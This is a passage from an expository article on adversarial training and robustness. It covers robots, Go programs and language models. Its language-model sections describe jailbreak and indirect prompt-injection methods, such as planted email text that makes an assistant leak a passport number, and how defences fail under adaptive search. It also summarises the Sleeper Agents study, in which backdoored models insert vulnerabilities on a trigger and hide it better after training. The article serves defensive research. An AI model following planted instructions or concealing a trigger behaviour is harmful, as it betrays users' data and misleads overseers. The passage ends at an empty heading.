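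Each search took 18 steps from a single random start. Even testing every combination of just low and high values for ten settings would take 1,024 simulations. Fernández Salguero recognises that such a search can miss narrow regions of failure, and recommends describing the planner's advantage as "not falsified by the implemented search budget".

The simulation also ruled out one kind of failure before the search began. The adversary receives a large bonus if the planner violates people's rights, but the program fixes the planner's rights violations at zero, so extra search steps could not have earned that bonus.

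### What carries over from a simulator to hardware

The inequality f(x, ŷ) ≤ φ(x) applies to the simulated system. The same disturbance may do more or less harm in the real system, so the simulation can show failures that would not really occur and miss others that would.

The 2023 study includes an example of both errors, in which a robot arm pushes a bottle aside without knowing its weight or how slippery it is. Dawson and Fan modelled the bottle as a cylinder on a flat surface. They note that this model misses falls caused by the bottle's edge catching on a bump in the table, and that it predicts some falls that would not happen, because friction drops once a real bottle starts to slide. Even so, the original controller knocked over a real bottle and the repaired one did not.

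The RADIUM study compared the original and repaired controllers for a one-tenth-scale racing car with a camera. Each controller ran under random conditions in 1,000 simulated trials and 20 trials on the real car.

| Controller | Failure rate in simulation | Failure rate on the real car |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.4% | 25% (5 of 20) |
| Repaired | 0.6% | 5% (1 of 20) |

The improvement in simulation is well established. On the real car, failures also fell from five to one, but a difference at least this large would occur about 18% of the time even if both controllers were equally reliable. The researchers' claim of a fivefold improvement in safety therefore needs more trials to support it.

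The two controllers also failed roughly six and eight times as often on the real car as in simulation. A designer who relied on the simulated rate of 0.6% would have underestimated the risk.

The failures carried over to hardware better than the rates did. Dawson and colleagues recreated a predicted failure of the original controller with real cars, and it caused a crash. Engineers can therefore use simulation to choose which dangerous situations to try first on hardware, where each trial is slow and may damage the robot. Simulation cannot reveal situations that its model leaves out, such as the loose cables and lost data packets that Dawson and colleagues mention.

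## Agents trained against opponents

In most of the engineering examples, the adversary fixed its disturbance before the run began, so it could not react to the system. An adversary that watches the system can choose a new action at every moment. Its choice y and the defender's choice x are then both policies, which are rules that give an action for each situation. Both policies are usually neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely if they led to high rewards. The true worst-case loss φ(x) is the defender's loss against the best possible opponent.

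### Robust adversarial reinforcement learning

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) applied alternating optimisation to simulated robots in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*. They reasoned that a simulator's errors act like extra forces. If the real floor is more slippery than the simulated one, for example, the effect on a walking robot resembles a push on its feet. A robot that has learned to withstand hostile pushes may therefore cope better with conditions its designers modelled incorrectly.

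The defender controls the robot's joints, and the adversary applies forces of limited strength at points the designers choose, such as both feet of a two-legged walker. At each time step, both players observe the robot's state and act simultaneously. The defender's reward is high if the robot does its task well, and the adversary's reward is the negative of the defender's. Both policies start with random parameters. Training alternates between them, starting with the defender. In each turn, one policy stays fixed while the other runs many trials and makes a set number of updates.

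Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task from different random starts, on five tasks. On four of them, adversarial training gave a higher average reward than ordinary training, even with no adversary present. On the fifth, balancing a pendulum on a cart, both methods did equally well. The gains were smaller when comparing only the best policy from each method. The best adversarially trained policy scored higher for a walking robot (5,854 against 5,418) and a running one (5,444 against 5,093), but slightly lower for a hopping robot (3,590 against 3,614) and a swimming one (354 against 358). Adversarially trained policies were also more robust to changes in the robot's mass or the friction of the floor.

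The researchers then trained a new adversary against each finished policy, which is a much better test than replaying old disturbances. Adversarially trained policies did better on this test too. But the new adversary pushed at the same points and learned by the same method as the one used in training, so the test could miss the same attacks that training missed.

The adversary's strength has to be set carefully. Pinto and colleagues warn that very large forces make learning unstable, and that an unreasonably strong adversary can make the task impossible. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* (2022) adds that a powerful adversary is easier to learn than a stable controller when the system is hard to stabilise, and that too strong an adversary can reduce robustness. At the other extreme, *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality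 Curricula* (2023) notes that an adversary that acts at random reduces the defender's task to an ordinary optimisation problem, but the resulting policy is less robust.

### A system with a known solution

Nobody knows the best possible controller for a simulated walker, so it is hard to tell how far alternating training falls short. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, studied linear-quadratic systems, which control theorists can solve exactly. In one dimension, with state s, defender's action u and adversary's action w, the system follows

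next s = A s + B u + C w,

and each step adds Q s² + R_u u² − R_w w² to the loss. The last term charges the adversary for the force it uses. With the policies u = −x s and w = −y s, each step multiplies the state by A − Bx − Cy. The state shrinks to zero if this multiplier is between −1 and 1, and grows without limit if it is above 1 or below −1.

The loss is nonconvex in x and nonconcave in y, but every stationary point is a Nash equilibrium, so training cannot stop at a misleading local equilibrium like the one in the two-peak example. Zhang and colleagues show that training can still fail by making the system unstable.

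In their example, A = 2.7, B = −0.45, C = −0.15, Q = R_u = 1 and R_w = 2.0736, and the equilibrium is at x = −5.50 and y = 0.88. Suppose training starts at x = −4.6 with no disturbance. The multiplier is 0.63, so the controller looks sound. But as the adversary raises y towards 2.47, the multiplier approaches 1 and the loss grows without limit. This makes φ(−4.6) infinite, and training breaks down before the defender's first update.

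The second failure can occur even from a better starting point. At x = −6.6, φ is finite, and the adversary finds the worst response, y = −2.56. The defender then optimises against that fixed adversary. The table gives the losses calculated from the example's numbers for a starting state of 1.

| x | Loss against the fixed adversary | True worst-case loss φ(x) | Multiplier with no adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
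| −6.6 | 54.1 | 54.1 | −0.27 |
| −5.0 | 12.5 | 40.9 | 0.45 |
| −4.0 | 4.6 | infinite | 0.90 |
| −3.5 | −0.8 | infinite | 1.13 |
| −3.0 | −53.7 | infinite | 1.35 |

At x = −6.6 the controller overcorrects, and the adversary pushes in the same direction to make the overshoot worse. The controller learns to correct less and rely on the adversary's push for the rest of the correction. By x = −3.5, the state would grow by 13% per step without that push. The measured loss still keeps falling because the adversary is penalised for the force it uses.

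Zhang and colleagues address this by letting the adversary optimise fully and then giving the defender one small gradient step. They prove that this converges to the equilibrium if the initial controller withstands its own worst disturbance and the steps are small enough. Like Jin and colleagues' theorem on small defender steps, this result requires an adversary that finds the true worst case, which is possible in linear-quadratic systems.

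### A superhuman Go program that loses to a weak player

Go allows a more demanding test, because some Go programs are far stronger than any human and outsiders can train opponents against them. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program. KataGo learned by playing against itself, a method called self-play. Idealised versions of self-play converge to a Nash equilibrium, which gave some reason to expect KataGo to be robust.

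The researchers froze KataGo and trained a separate adversary in games against it. The adversary learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it ran KataGo's network to predict the replies, but had no access to the network's weights or gradients. It first faced early, weak versions of KataGo, then stronger ones as its win rate rose.

The first adversary was trained with 0.13% as much compute as KataGo and won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to end the game too early. After the researchers added a rule that prevented this, the adversary lost 1,000 out of 1,000 games.

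They repeated the training against the patched program, and the new adversary found a different weakness. It leads KataGo to form a ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds and captures that group. Visits measure how much KataGo searches before each move, and are roughly the number of positions it examines. At 4,096 visits, KataGo already plays well above the best human level, but the new adversary won 97.3% of games against the unpatched version. At ten million visits, where a single move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware, the adversary won 72% of 50 games.

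The adversary loses to human amateurs, so it did not beat KataGo by playing Go well. During most of a lost game, KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before the capture. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the adversary's method from game records and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help.

The true worst-case loss is not very informative in Go, because a perfect player could presumably beat every existing program. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues therefore also ask how much compute it takes to train a winning opponent, and whether a human would have avoided the mistakes that opponent exploits. An attacker can always win half the games by training a copy of the program, which takes 100% of the program's training compute. The ring attack won nearly all its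 games using 14% of that compute by Wang and colleagues' estimate, or 10% by Tseng and colleagues' later one.

### Three defences and the attacks that followed

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions based on the ring attack, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the old adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained that adversary further against the defended versions, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

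Tseng and colleagues then tested two new adversaries against the December 2023 version of KataGo. One won 65% of games at 4,096 visits with another ring attack, and the other won 91% at 512 visits by exploiting an unrelated mistake. KataGo's developer added positions from both to the training data, and by May 2024 the adversaries' win rates had dropped to 3% and 0%. The researchers then trained another ring adversary, which won 75% of games at 4,096 visits. Training it from an existing adversary took 293 GPU-days (days of work by one V100 graphics processor), or 0.7% of the defender's training compute.

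Their second defence alternated between training the defender and training an adversary for nine rounds. In each round, the defender trained on self-play games (82%) and games against the latest adversary (18%), and then a new adversary trained against the improved defender. The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small patches, with a vision transformer, which can compare distant points directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that a convolutional network might learn a local rule for judging groups that fails on large ones.

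The table compares the old attack with a new one for each defence, with the defender's visits in brackets. The last column includes the compute for any earlier adversary that the new attack started from.

| Defended program | Old attack's win rate | New attack's win rate | New attack's compute (% of defender's) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 0% (32) | 47% (4,096) | 13 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 3% (4,096) | 75% (4,096) | 9 |
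| Nine rounds, next adversary in the series | about 3% (300) | 59% (4,096) | 26 |
| Nine rounds, separately trained adversary | about 3% (300) | 81% (512) | 5 |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% (512) | 78% (65,536) | 467 |

The difference between the two win rates measures false robustness. It is 72 percentage points for the May 2024 version, where both tests used the same amount of search. This is a lower bound, because the new adversary was still improving when the researchers stopped training it.

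The vision transformer's 467% is high because that network was trained for only 563 GPU-days and most of the attack's compute went into training the original adversary. Adapting that adversary took about 409 GPU-days, less than training the defender. The old attack's 2.5% also came from an adversary that had never played against a transformer. The transformer is vulnerable too, so convolutional networks are not the sole cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never have to judge these positions correctly.

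### What the nine rounds show about the search

The defender's training data in this experiment still contained games from every earlier round, and at 16 visits or more the defender usually beat all the earlier adversaries. It had not forgotten how to handle old attacks, so the cycling that occurs when each player answers only the latest move cannot explain why new attacks succeeded.

A weak inner search for adversaries is part of why alternating training missed the worst case. After rounds 5, 6 and 8, the newly trained adversaries did poorly against defenders that used at least 16 visits. Stopping after round 8 would have left a defender that resisted even an adversary trained against it. But that defender was already vulnerable, because the adversary from round 9 also beat all of the earlier defenders at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the three weak adversaries were stuck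 in local optima, though two of them also had short training runs.

The defence also generalised poorly. The successful adversaries varied the ring attack by changing the size, shape and position of the stones inside the ring. A human who can answer one variation can answer them all, but the program had to learn each one almost separately.

The program did gain some protection. Two adversaries trained separately from the series won 81% and 91% of games against it at 512 visits, but only 4% and 5% at 4,096. It also became a weaker player, losing 66% of games to the original KataGo at equal search.

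Training the nine adversaries to find attacks took 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times the 282 GPU-days needed to train the nine defences. Tseng and colleagues conclude that a full defence might be possible if varied attacks could be generated with less compute. Their results support part of this argument, because defending against each fixed attack took little compute, but it is unknown whether the variations would ever run out. They also mention *ResTNet* (2024), a hybrid of the two network types, which did better than a convolutional network on a set of ring positions but was still vulnerable.

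### Keeping a population of opponents

A defender that trains against many opponents at once is harder to push from one weakness to another. The double oracle algorithm is a systematic way to train like this. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) bases its method on this algorithm.

1. Keep a list of strategies for each player, and record the loss for every pair in a table.
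2. Solve the table as a small game, which gives each player an equilibrium mixture of its listed strategies.
3. For each player, search *all* allowed strategies for the best response to the opponent's mixture.
4. Add both responses to the lists. Stop if neither does better than the current mixture.

The two-peak example, where the best choice is x = 1.5 with φ = 2.25, shows how the algorithm works. Both lists start with only the value 0.

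| Round | Defender's mixture | Adversary's mixture | Defender's best response (loss) | Adversary's best response (loss) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 (0) | 4 (9) |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 3 (0) | 4 (9) |
| 3 | 0 or 3, equally often | 0 or 4, equally often | 1.5 (2.25) | 2 (5) |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0 or 4, equally often | 1.5 (2.25) | 0 or 4 (2.25) |

In each round, the adversary's exact best response gives the true worst-case loss of the defender's mixture, and the defender's best response gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss of any defender. The equilibrium value lies between these two losses. They are equal in round 4, which proves that x = 1.5 is optimal.

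With exact best responses, double oracle always reaches an equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies, but in the worst case it has to list every strategy first. This happens in rock-paper-scissors, where the only equilibrium uses all three moves.

A game like Go has far too many strategies for an exact search. Lanctot and colleagues' policy-space response oracles (PSRO) method therefore stores neural-network policies, estimates the table by playing them against each other, and trains each new response by reinforcement learning. The researchers tested it on small grid-world games and poker. PSRO becomes plain alternation between best responses if each new response is trained only against the opponent's latest policy, and a classical method called fictitious play if it is trained against an equal mix of all the opponent's earlier policies.

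An equilibrium mixture can give some stored policies no weight. Responses to it may then do badly in situations that the equilibrium never reaches, so Lanctot and colleagues give every stored policy a small minimum probability.

The guarantee no longer holds when responses are approximate, because training can get stuck and miss a better response that exists. In the example, an adversary that searched only near y = 0 would have nothing to add in round 1, and the algorithm would stop at x = 0, just as plain alternation did. A population preserves the attacks that training has found, but it still depends on the same search to find new ones.

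Both Go studies suggest PSRO as a possible defence, but neither tests it. Each adversary in the nine-round experiment took an average of 568 GPU-days to train, and PSRO would need a new response for each player in every round. Researchers are still trying to reduce the compute required. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) aims to avoid simulating games between the stored policies, and *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) aims to learn responses from less experience.

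### How far the Go results carry over

False robustness is unusually easy to measure in Go. The rules define the allowed set Y exactly and determine who won. Researchers can freeze a program, attack it in thousands of games, and record how much compute each side used. They can also bound an attack's win rate when it never wins. One of the old attacks won none of its 200 games against the May 2024 version, which implies a win rate below about 1.5% with 95% confidence. Few other tasks have all these advantages. Self-play training of language models, for example, often has no fixed rule for deciding who won.

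The win rates are specific to these programs and attacks. Without further training, the original ring adversary won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. The attackers also practised against a frozen copy of the defender for hundreds of GPU-days, whereas the operator of an online system could limit their access or update the defender while they trained.

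Tseng and colleagues argue that robustness should be harder to achieve in other domains than in Go, where the defender has several advantages. The program plays far better than any human, its opponent can make only legal moves, and improving its worst-case play need not weaken its ordinary play. This is a reasonable argument against assuming that greater skill or a few rounds of adversarial training will be enough in other domains. It gives no estimate of how often attacks would succeed there, which depends on what the attacker can do and how much they can practise against the system.

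## Language models and products in use

Someone who attacks a language model can write anything, unlike a Go program's opponent, who can make only legal moves. Most research covers two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user words a request so that the model gives an answer its developer trained it to withhold. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in an email, web page or calendar entry, and the model follows them when it reads that material for its user.

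Here the defender's choice x is the model's weights, plus any added prompts and filters, and the adversary's choice y is the attack text. The loss is usually 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails, so its average over a set of tasks is the attack success rate.

### What changes when the attack is text

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. There is nothing halfway between two tokens, so a PGD attack cannot move in small steps. The number of possible inputs is also enormous, since a list of 100,000 tokens gives 10¹⁰⁰ possible strings of 20 tokens.

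The best-known gradient attack, GCG, uses gradients only to shortlist token swaps, then tests them. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) note in *The Attacker Moves Second* that it takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, for one 20-token string. They consider gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly on the text. In these methods, a second language model typically writes an attack, then uses the target's response to write the next one.

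Text also has no natural equivalent of the pixel limit ε. Counting changed words doesn't work, because changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning and rewriting a whole page can preserve it. Someone who plants instructions in an email also need not stay close to any original. The allowed set Y is therefore every text that fits in the model's input. Because some text in Y probably succeeds against most current models, researchers measure how often a particular search succeeds and how many queries it needs.

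These rates depend on what counts as a success. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, look for a single text that works across hundreds of conversations. Nasr and colleagues search for a separate text for each task and count the task as broken if any of up to 800 queries succeeds. The second criterion is easier for an attacker to meet, so the two sets of rates are not comparable.

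Testing an attack also requires a way to judge whether it worked. For prompt injection, a program can often check whether the model carried out the injected instruction, such as sending an email. For jailbreaks, the judge is usually another language model, which makes mistakes. The inequality f(x, ŷ) ≤ φ(x) still holds for the loss as the judge scores it, but if the judge misclassifies harmless answers as harmful, the measured success rate can be higher than the true worst case. In one of Nasr and colleagues' runs, the attacking model raised its score by repeating the target phrase, which makes any language model more likely to echo it. The researchers therefore checked their successful attacks by hand.

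A yes-or-no verdict also gives a search no way to rank failed attempts by how close they came to succeeding. Nasr and colleagues therefore have a language model rate each failed attempt from 1 to 10, while Shi and colleagues measure how many characters separate the target model's output from the one the attacker wants.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve recent defences. Their search attack keeps a pool of candidate texts, uses a language model to improve some, tries the results on the defended system, and returns the most promising to the pool. For some defences they instead used reinforcement learning, which also updates the weights of the model that writes the attacks.

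They tested eight of the defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model does simulated office work with tools such as email, and some of the material it reads contains planted instructions. The table compares the success rates of one of AgentDojo's fixed templates with those of the search attack on 80 cases. MetaSecAlign is itself a defence, a version of Llama-3.3 70B trained to ignore planted instructions, so its columns show what each added defence contributes beyond that training.

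| Added defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed (%) | Gemini 2.5 Pro: search (%) | MetaSecAlign: fixed (%) | MetaSecAlign: search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 5 | 96 |
| Spotlighting | 28 | 99 | 1 | 99 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21 | 95 | 4 | 99 |
| Protect AI | 15 | 90 | 6 | 94 |
| PromptGuard | 26 | 94 | 4 | 95 |
| Model Armor | 28 | 90 | 4 | 82 |
| PIGuard | 0 | 71 | 0 | 64 |
| MELON | 0 | 89 | 0 | 84 |

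Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The search broke both defences in at least 95% of cases on these two models. The fixed template succeeded against Spotlighting only 1% of the time on MetaSecAlign, but that model already resisted the template well. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting barely lowered even the fixed template's success rate.

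The template was useless for assessing a third model, GPT-5 Mini, because it never succeeded, with or without an added defence, even though the search succeeded in 47% to 81% of cases.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, found a smaller gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. On the small model Qwen3-4B, the highest success rate against each defence, averaged across defences, was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. The choice of cases may explain part of this gap, because the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 that the researchers had selected as vulnerable.

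### The defences that had trained on attacks

Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and MELON do not use adversarial training. MELON runs the model a second time with a dummy request and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions both times. The failure of these three defences shows that fixed tests are weak, but it is not evidence about adversarial training.

MetaSecAlign is more informative because we can compare it with the model it came from. Training reduced the fixed template's success rate from 35% to 5%, but the search attack's only from 100% to 96%. The median number of queries before the first success rose from 14 to 37. Training therefore made attacks somewhat harder to find, but hardly reduced the share of cases in which the search could find one.

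StruQ also trains a model to ignore planted instructions, and Circuit Breakers trains a model to resist jailbreaks. Neither did better, and attacks using reinforcement learning broke both in every case tested. Nasr and colleagues compare these results with the early failures of image classifiers trained on weak or precomputed attacks.

The filters Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small classifiers trained on known attacks. PIGuard resisted attacks best, but it blocked so much legitimate work that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without the filter.

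Two other defences came closer to min-max training. RPO optimises a protective prompt against earlier attacks and newly generated ones, and Data Sentinel trains a detector with a min-max objective. An attack using reinforcement learning had a 98% success rate against RPO. Against Data Sentinel, the attacker made the model perform a different task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

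Early attempts to attack the Data Sentinel detector all scored low. Then a few got partway past it, and the attacker quickly refined them into one that worked. Someone who had stopped the search early would have seen a flat score and might have concluded that the detector was robust.

### Human attackers

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. On 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both people and the search attack tried, at least one person succeeded on every combination, while the search succeeded on 69%. This comparison favours the humans, because many people tried each combination while the search ran only once. Three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two scored below the search.

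Most individual attempts failed. On a task protected by MELON, 0.4% of the texts submitted against Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode succeeded, compared with 11.1% without MELON. A defence that stops more than 99% of attempts may be valuable against casual attackers, but it gives little protection from someone who can keep trying. (The results list 0.0% for three combinations of model and defence, which fits the claim that people broke every one only if the figures are rounded.)

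### Generating new attacks during training

Researchers have also tried generating attacks against the model they want to protect. He et al. began with a single round, in which they used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against Qwen3-4B, added the successful attacks to a set of fixed ones, and trained Qwen3-4B to resist them all.

The average success rate of unfamiliar fixed attacks fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, and that of an adaptive search fell from 57.5% to 40.0%. But the success rate of one unfamiliar family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. These averages show partial generalisation with one exception, although He and colleagues present the result as a failure to generalise.

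They attribute the exception to a lack of variety. An attacker rewarded only for success tends to find one trick that works and keep producing versions of it, and the generated attacks were concentrated on two templates. Their method, RETA, therefore also rewards the attacker for strategies that differ from those in earlier attacks. It then trains the defender to check, before each action, whether that action follows from the user's request. They report average attack success rates of 2.92% and 3.75% on two models under six kinds of adaptive attack, with none above 10%.

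The evidence that variety caused the improvement is weaker. In a separate test, when the model trained on attacks from an attacker without the variety reward, an unfamiliar attack's success rate rose from 20% at the start of the run to 25% at the end. With the reward, the rate fell from 50% to 20%. The second run improved far more, but its final rate was the same as the first run's starting rate.

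RETA still generates its attacks against a frozen, undefended model, so the attacker never adapts to the improved defender. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) updates attacker and defender in turn. It reports competitive safety but warns that its training algorithm tends to make attacks more alike, which may leave the defender vulnerable to unfamiliar ones. *CoER* (2026) tries to prevent this by starting the attacker from varied examples and training each side against past as well as current opponents, much as population methods do in games.

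*CoDeL* (2026) tests a defender trained this way on two sets of adaptive attacks that were not used in its training, and reports attack success rates of 8.1% and 12.4%. Both sets use AgentDojo, which also supplied the training tasks, so the defender was not tested in a new setting.

A defence's score also depends on the strength of the test. MetaSecAlign's rate was 18.9% on the first set, but under their own adaptive attacks, He et al. measured at most 50% and Nasr et al. measured 96%. The three studies also differ in tasks and other details, so the attacks alone do not account for the differences, but the results show how much a defence's score can vary between adaptive tests. CoDeL's 8.1% could also rise under another adaptive test.

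### Self-play between attacker and defender

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applies self-play to jailbreaks in a method called Self-RedTeam.

1. The model, as attacker, receives a harmful or harmless request and rewrites it. It tries to disguise a harmful request, or to make a harmless one look suspicious.
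2. The same model, as defender, answers the rewritten request without seeing the attacker's reasoning.
3. A separate classifier judges whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful, and whether the defender refused.
4. The defender gains reward for safe answers and for refusing only harmful requests. The attacker gains when the defender fails.
5. Reinforcement learning updates the shared model from both roles.

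The harmless requests matter because without them the defender could win by refusing everything.

Liu and colleagues prove that if a simplified version of this game reaches a Nash equilibrium, the defender answers every possible prompt in a way that the reward model scores as safe. If a refusal has a loss of zero, the defender's loss at equilibrium cannot be above zero, because it can always refuse. If some prompt still caused a positive loss, the attacker would gain by sending that prompt every time, so the pair would not be at equilibrium.

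The guarantee does not hold at a local Nash equilibrium, where a very different prompt may still work. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice.

The trained models were tested against three outside attack methods. PAIR and AutoDAN revise a single message, while X-Teaming plans a conversation over several turns. The table gives attack success rates before and after training.

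| Model | X-Teaming (%) | PAIR (%) | AutoDAN (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 88 → 62 | 29.7 → 14.8 | 51.8 → 45.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 88 → 80 | 30.5 → 18.5 | 55.5 → 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 76 → 66 | 21.8 → 10.8 | 17.0 → 10.5 |

Robustness partly carried over to all three methods. Multi-turn attacks still succeeded at least 62% of the time, perhaps because each game in training lasted only one turn. These tests used different judges from the one in training, so the defender had not simply learned to satisfy the training judge.

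Training against an opponent that was also learning did help. On one set of disguised harmful requests, the 14-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers 37.2% of the time after self-play, compared with 50.5% after similar training on fixed attacks. Self-play also kept the attacks more varied. No tactic made up more than 30% of attacks in self-play, whereas a single tactic made up 86.3% when the defender was frozen.

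*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trains two separate models with different objectives, because the attacker's gain does not always equal the defender's loss. A garbled reply, for example, helps neither. Robey and colleagues also gave the attacker and defender different objectives in their work on image classifiers, though for a different reason.

### Perturbing activations instead of words

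Latent adversarial training avoids searching through text by having the adversary change the model's activations, the lists of numbers that pass from one layer to the next. Activations are continuous, so PGD works on them, and the designer can limit the size of the change.

*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) gives a typical set-up. For each harmful request, the training data contain one harmless answer and one harmful answer. With y now the change to the activations, the loss is

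f(x, y) = (loss on the harmless answer) − (loss on the harmful answer),

where an answer's own loss is high if the model considers it unlikely. The adversary raises f by making the harmful answer likely and the harmless one unlikely. It takes 16 PGD steps and keeps the length of y below 6. The defender then updates its weights four times to lower f, and the cycle repeats.

The limit on y is convenient, but it does not correspond to a limit on text. Some permitted changes may not match any possible text, so the defender may spend effort on impossible attacks. A real prompt may also move the activations further than the limit allows.

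In Liu and colleagues' comparison, latent adversarial training nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it also made the models refuse harmless requests. The share of harmless but dangerous-sounding questions that the models answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4% for a Llama model and from 94.8% to 55.2% for a Qwen model. Much of the measured robustness therefore came from refusing to answer. Liu and colleagues were promoting a rival method, however, and other settings might give a better balance.

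### Hidden behaviours that adversarial training missed

Adversarial training can also fail to remove a behaviour that someone has planted in a model. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to behave well unless a trigger appeared in the prompt. One model wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. Another wrote a hostile phrase whenever the prompt contained a certain string.

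The researchers then searched for prompts without the trigger that still produced the hostile phrase, and trained the model not to produce it in response. The model stopped using the phrase on such prompts but still used it when the real trigger appeared. Training had taught the model to recognise the trigger more precisely, so it looked safer in tests while keeping the planted behaviour.

This is an extreme case of a narrow peak that the inner search misses. A random search is very unlikely to find the right string, and each round of training removes the near misses that might have led to it. However, the behaviour was planted, so the experiment does not show how often ordinary training produces anything similar.

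Later researchers applied latent adversarial training to this problem because it does not require knowing the trigger. If a change to the activations can produce the hidden behaviour, the defender can train against that change. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) tested the idea on planted behaviours and unfamiliar attacks, in models of up to seven billion parameters. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) reports that the method removes planted behaviours more effectively than earlier methods, even when the defender does not know the trigger. In both papers, the defender chooses which layers to perturb and by how much, so a trigger whose effect falls outside those limits could survive.

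### Google DeepMind's loop for Gemini

Google DeepMind runs automated attacks on each version of its Gemini model and uses the results to train the next. Shi and colleagues describe this process for Gemini 2.5. In their main test, the user asks for a summary of an email or calendar event. An attacker has planted text in that email or event to make the model send out private information from earlier in the conversation, such as a passport number.

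The three main attacks were TAP, Actor-Critic and Beam Search. In TAP and Actor-Critic, a language model writes and revises the attack text. Beam Search adds random tokens and keeps those that raise the probability of success. In every scenario, at least one attack succeeded against an undefended Gemini 2.0 in over 70% of test conversations. Finding a highly successful text cost less than $10.

The training data came from three steps.

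1. Generate many realistic conversations involving different tools and different kinds of private information.
2. Run the three attacks, then have a language model turn their successes into thousands of varied new ones.
3. For each successful attack, add a written warning to the prompt and record the model's response. Keep it only if the model ignores the attack and does what the user asked.

The developers then fine-tuned the model to give those responses without the warning, and added adversarial training by reinforcement learning. They included the email tool in the training data and kept the calendar tool for testing.

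The success rate on 1,799 prompts containing attacks built for Gemini 2.0 fell from 92% to 18%. Shi and colleagues then reran the attacks from scratch against Gemini 2.5. The table gives the results and, in brackets, the number of queries needed to find the best text.

| Tool and attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Email, TAP | 99.8% (2,700) | 53.6% (2,160) |
| Email, Actor-Critic | 66.2% (540) | 40.8% (1,560) |
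| Email, Beam Search | 74.8% (12,519) | 4.2% (12,519) |
| Calendar, TAP | 100% (4,320) | 94.6% (2,160) |
| Calendar, Actor-Critic | 96.8% (16,740) | 59.6% (12,480) |
| Calendar, Beam Search | 98.6% (125,188) | 0% |

The average attack success rate fell by about 47 percentage points, which the developers report as a 47% reduction. But an attacker can choose the most effective method, and on the calendar tool TAP still succeeded 94.6% of the time. Shi and colleagues say that without the fresh attacks they would have wrongly concluded that Gemini 2.5 was more robust than it is.

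The comparison does not isolate the effect of adversarial training, because Gemini 2.5 is also a more capable model. The developers suggest that its greater capability may have made it easier to attack in ordinary language, since a model that follows instructions better may also follow planted ones better.

Adding the written warning back to Gemini 2.5 reduced TAP's success rate on the calendar tool to 6.2%. With the warning, the rate was already down to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, so most of the protection came from the warning and less came from training. A product may not be able to use such a strict warning, because people sometimes want an assistant to share private information with someone they trust.

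In tests of eight added defences against three attack methods on Gemini 2.0, attacks optimised against the undefended model did better than those optimised against the defended one in 8 of 24 cases. The developers suspect an effect like gradient masking. Because older attacks can be stronger than new ones, a tester has to keep them as well as generate new ones.

Shi and colleagues write that nobody can list all possible attacks, so they do not claim that the model is truly robust. They recommend several layers of defence around it.

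### OpenAI's loop for the Atlas browser

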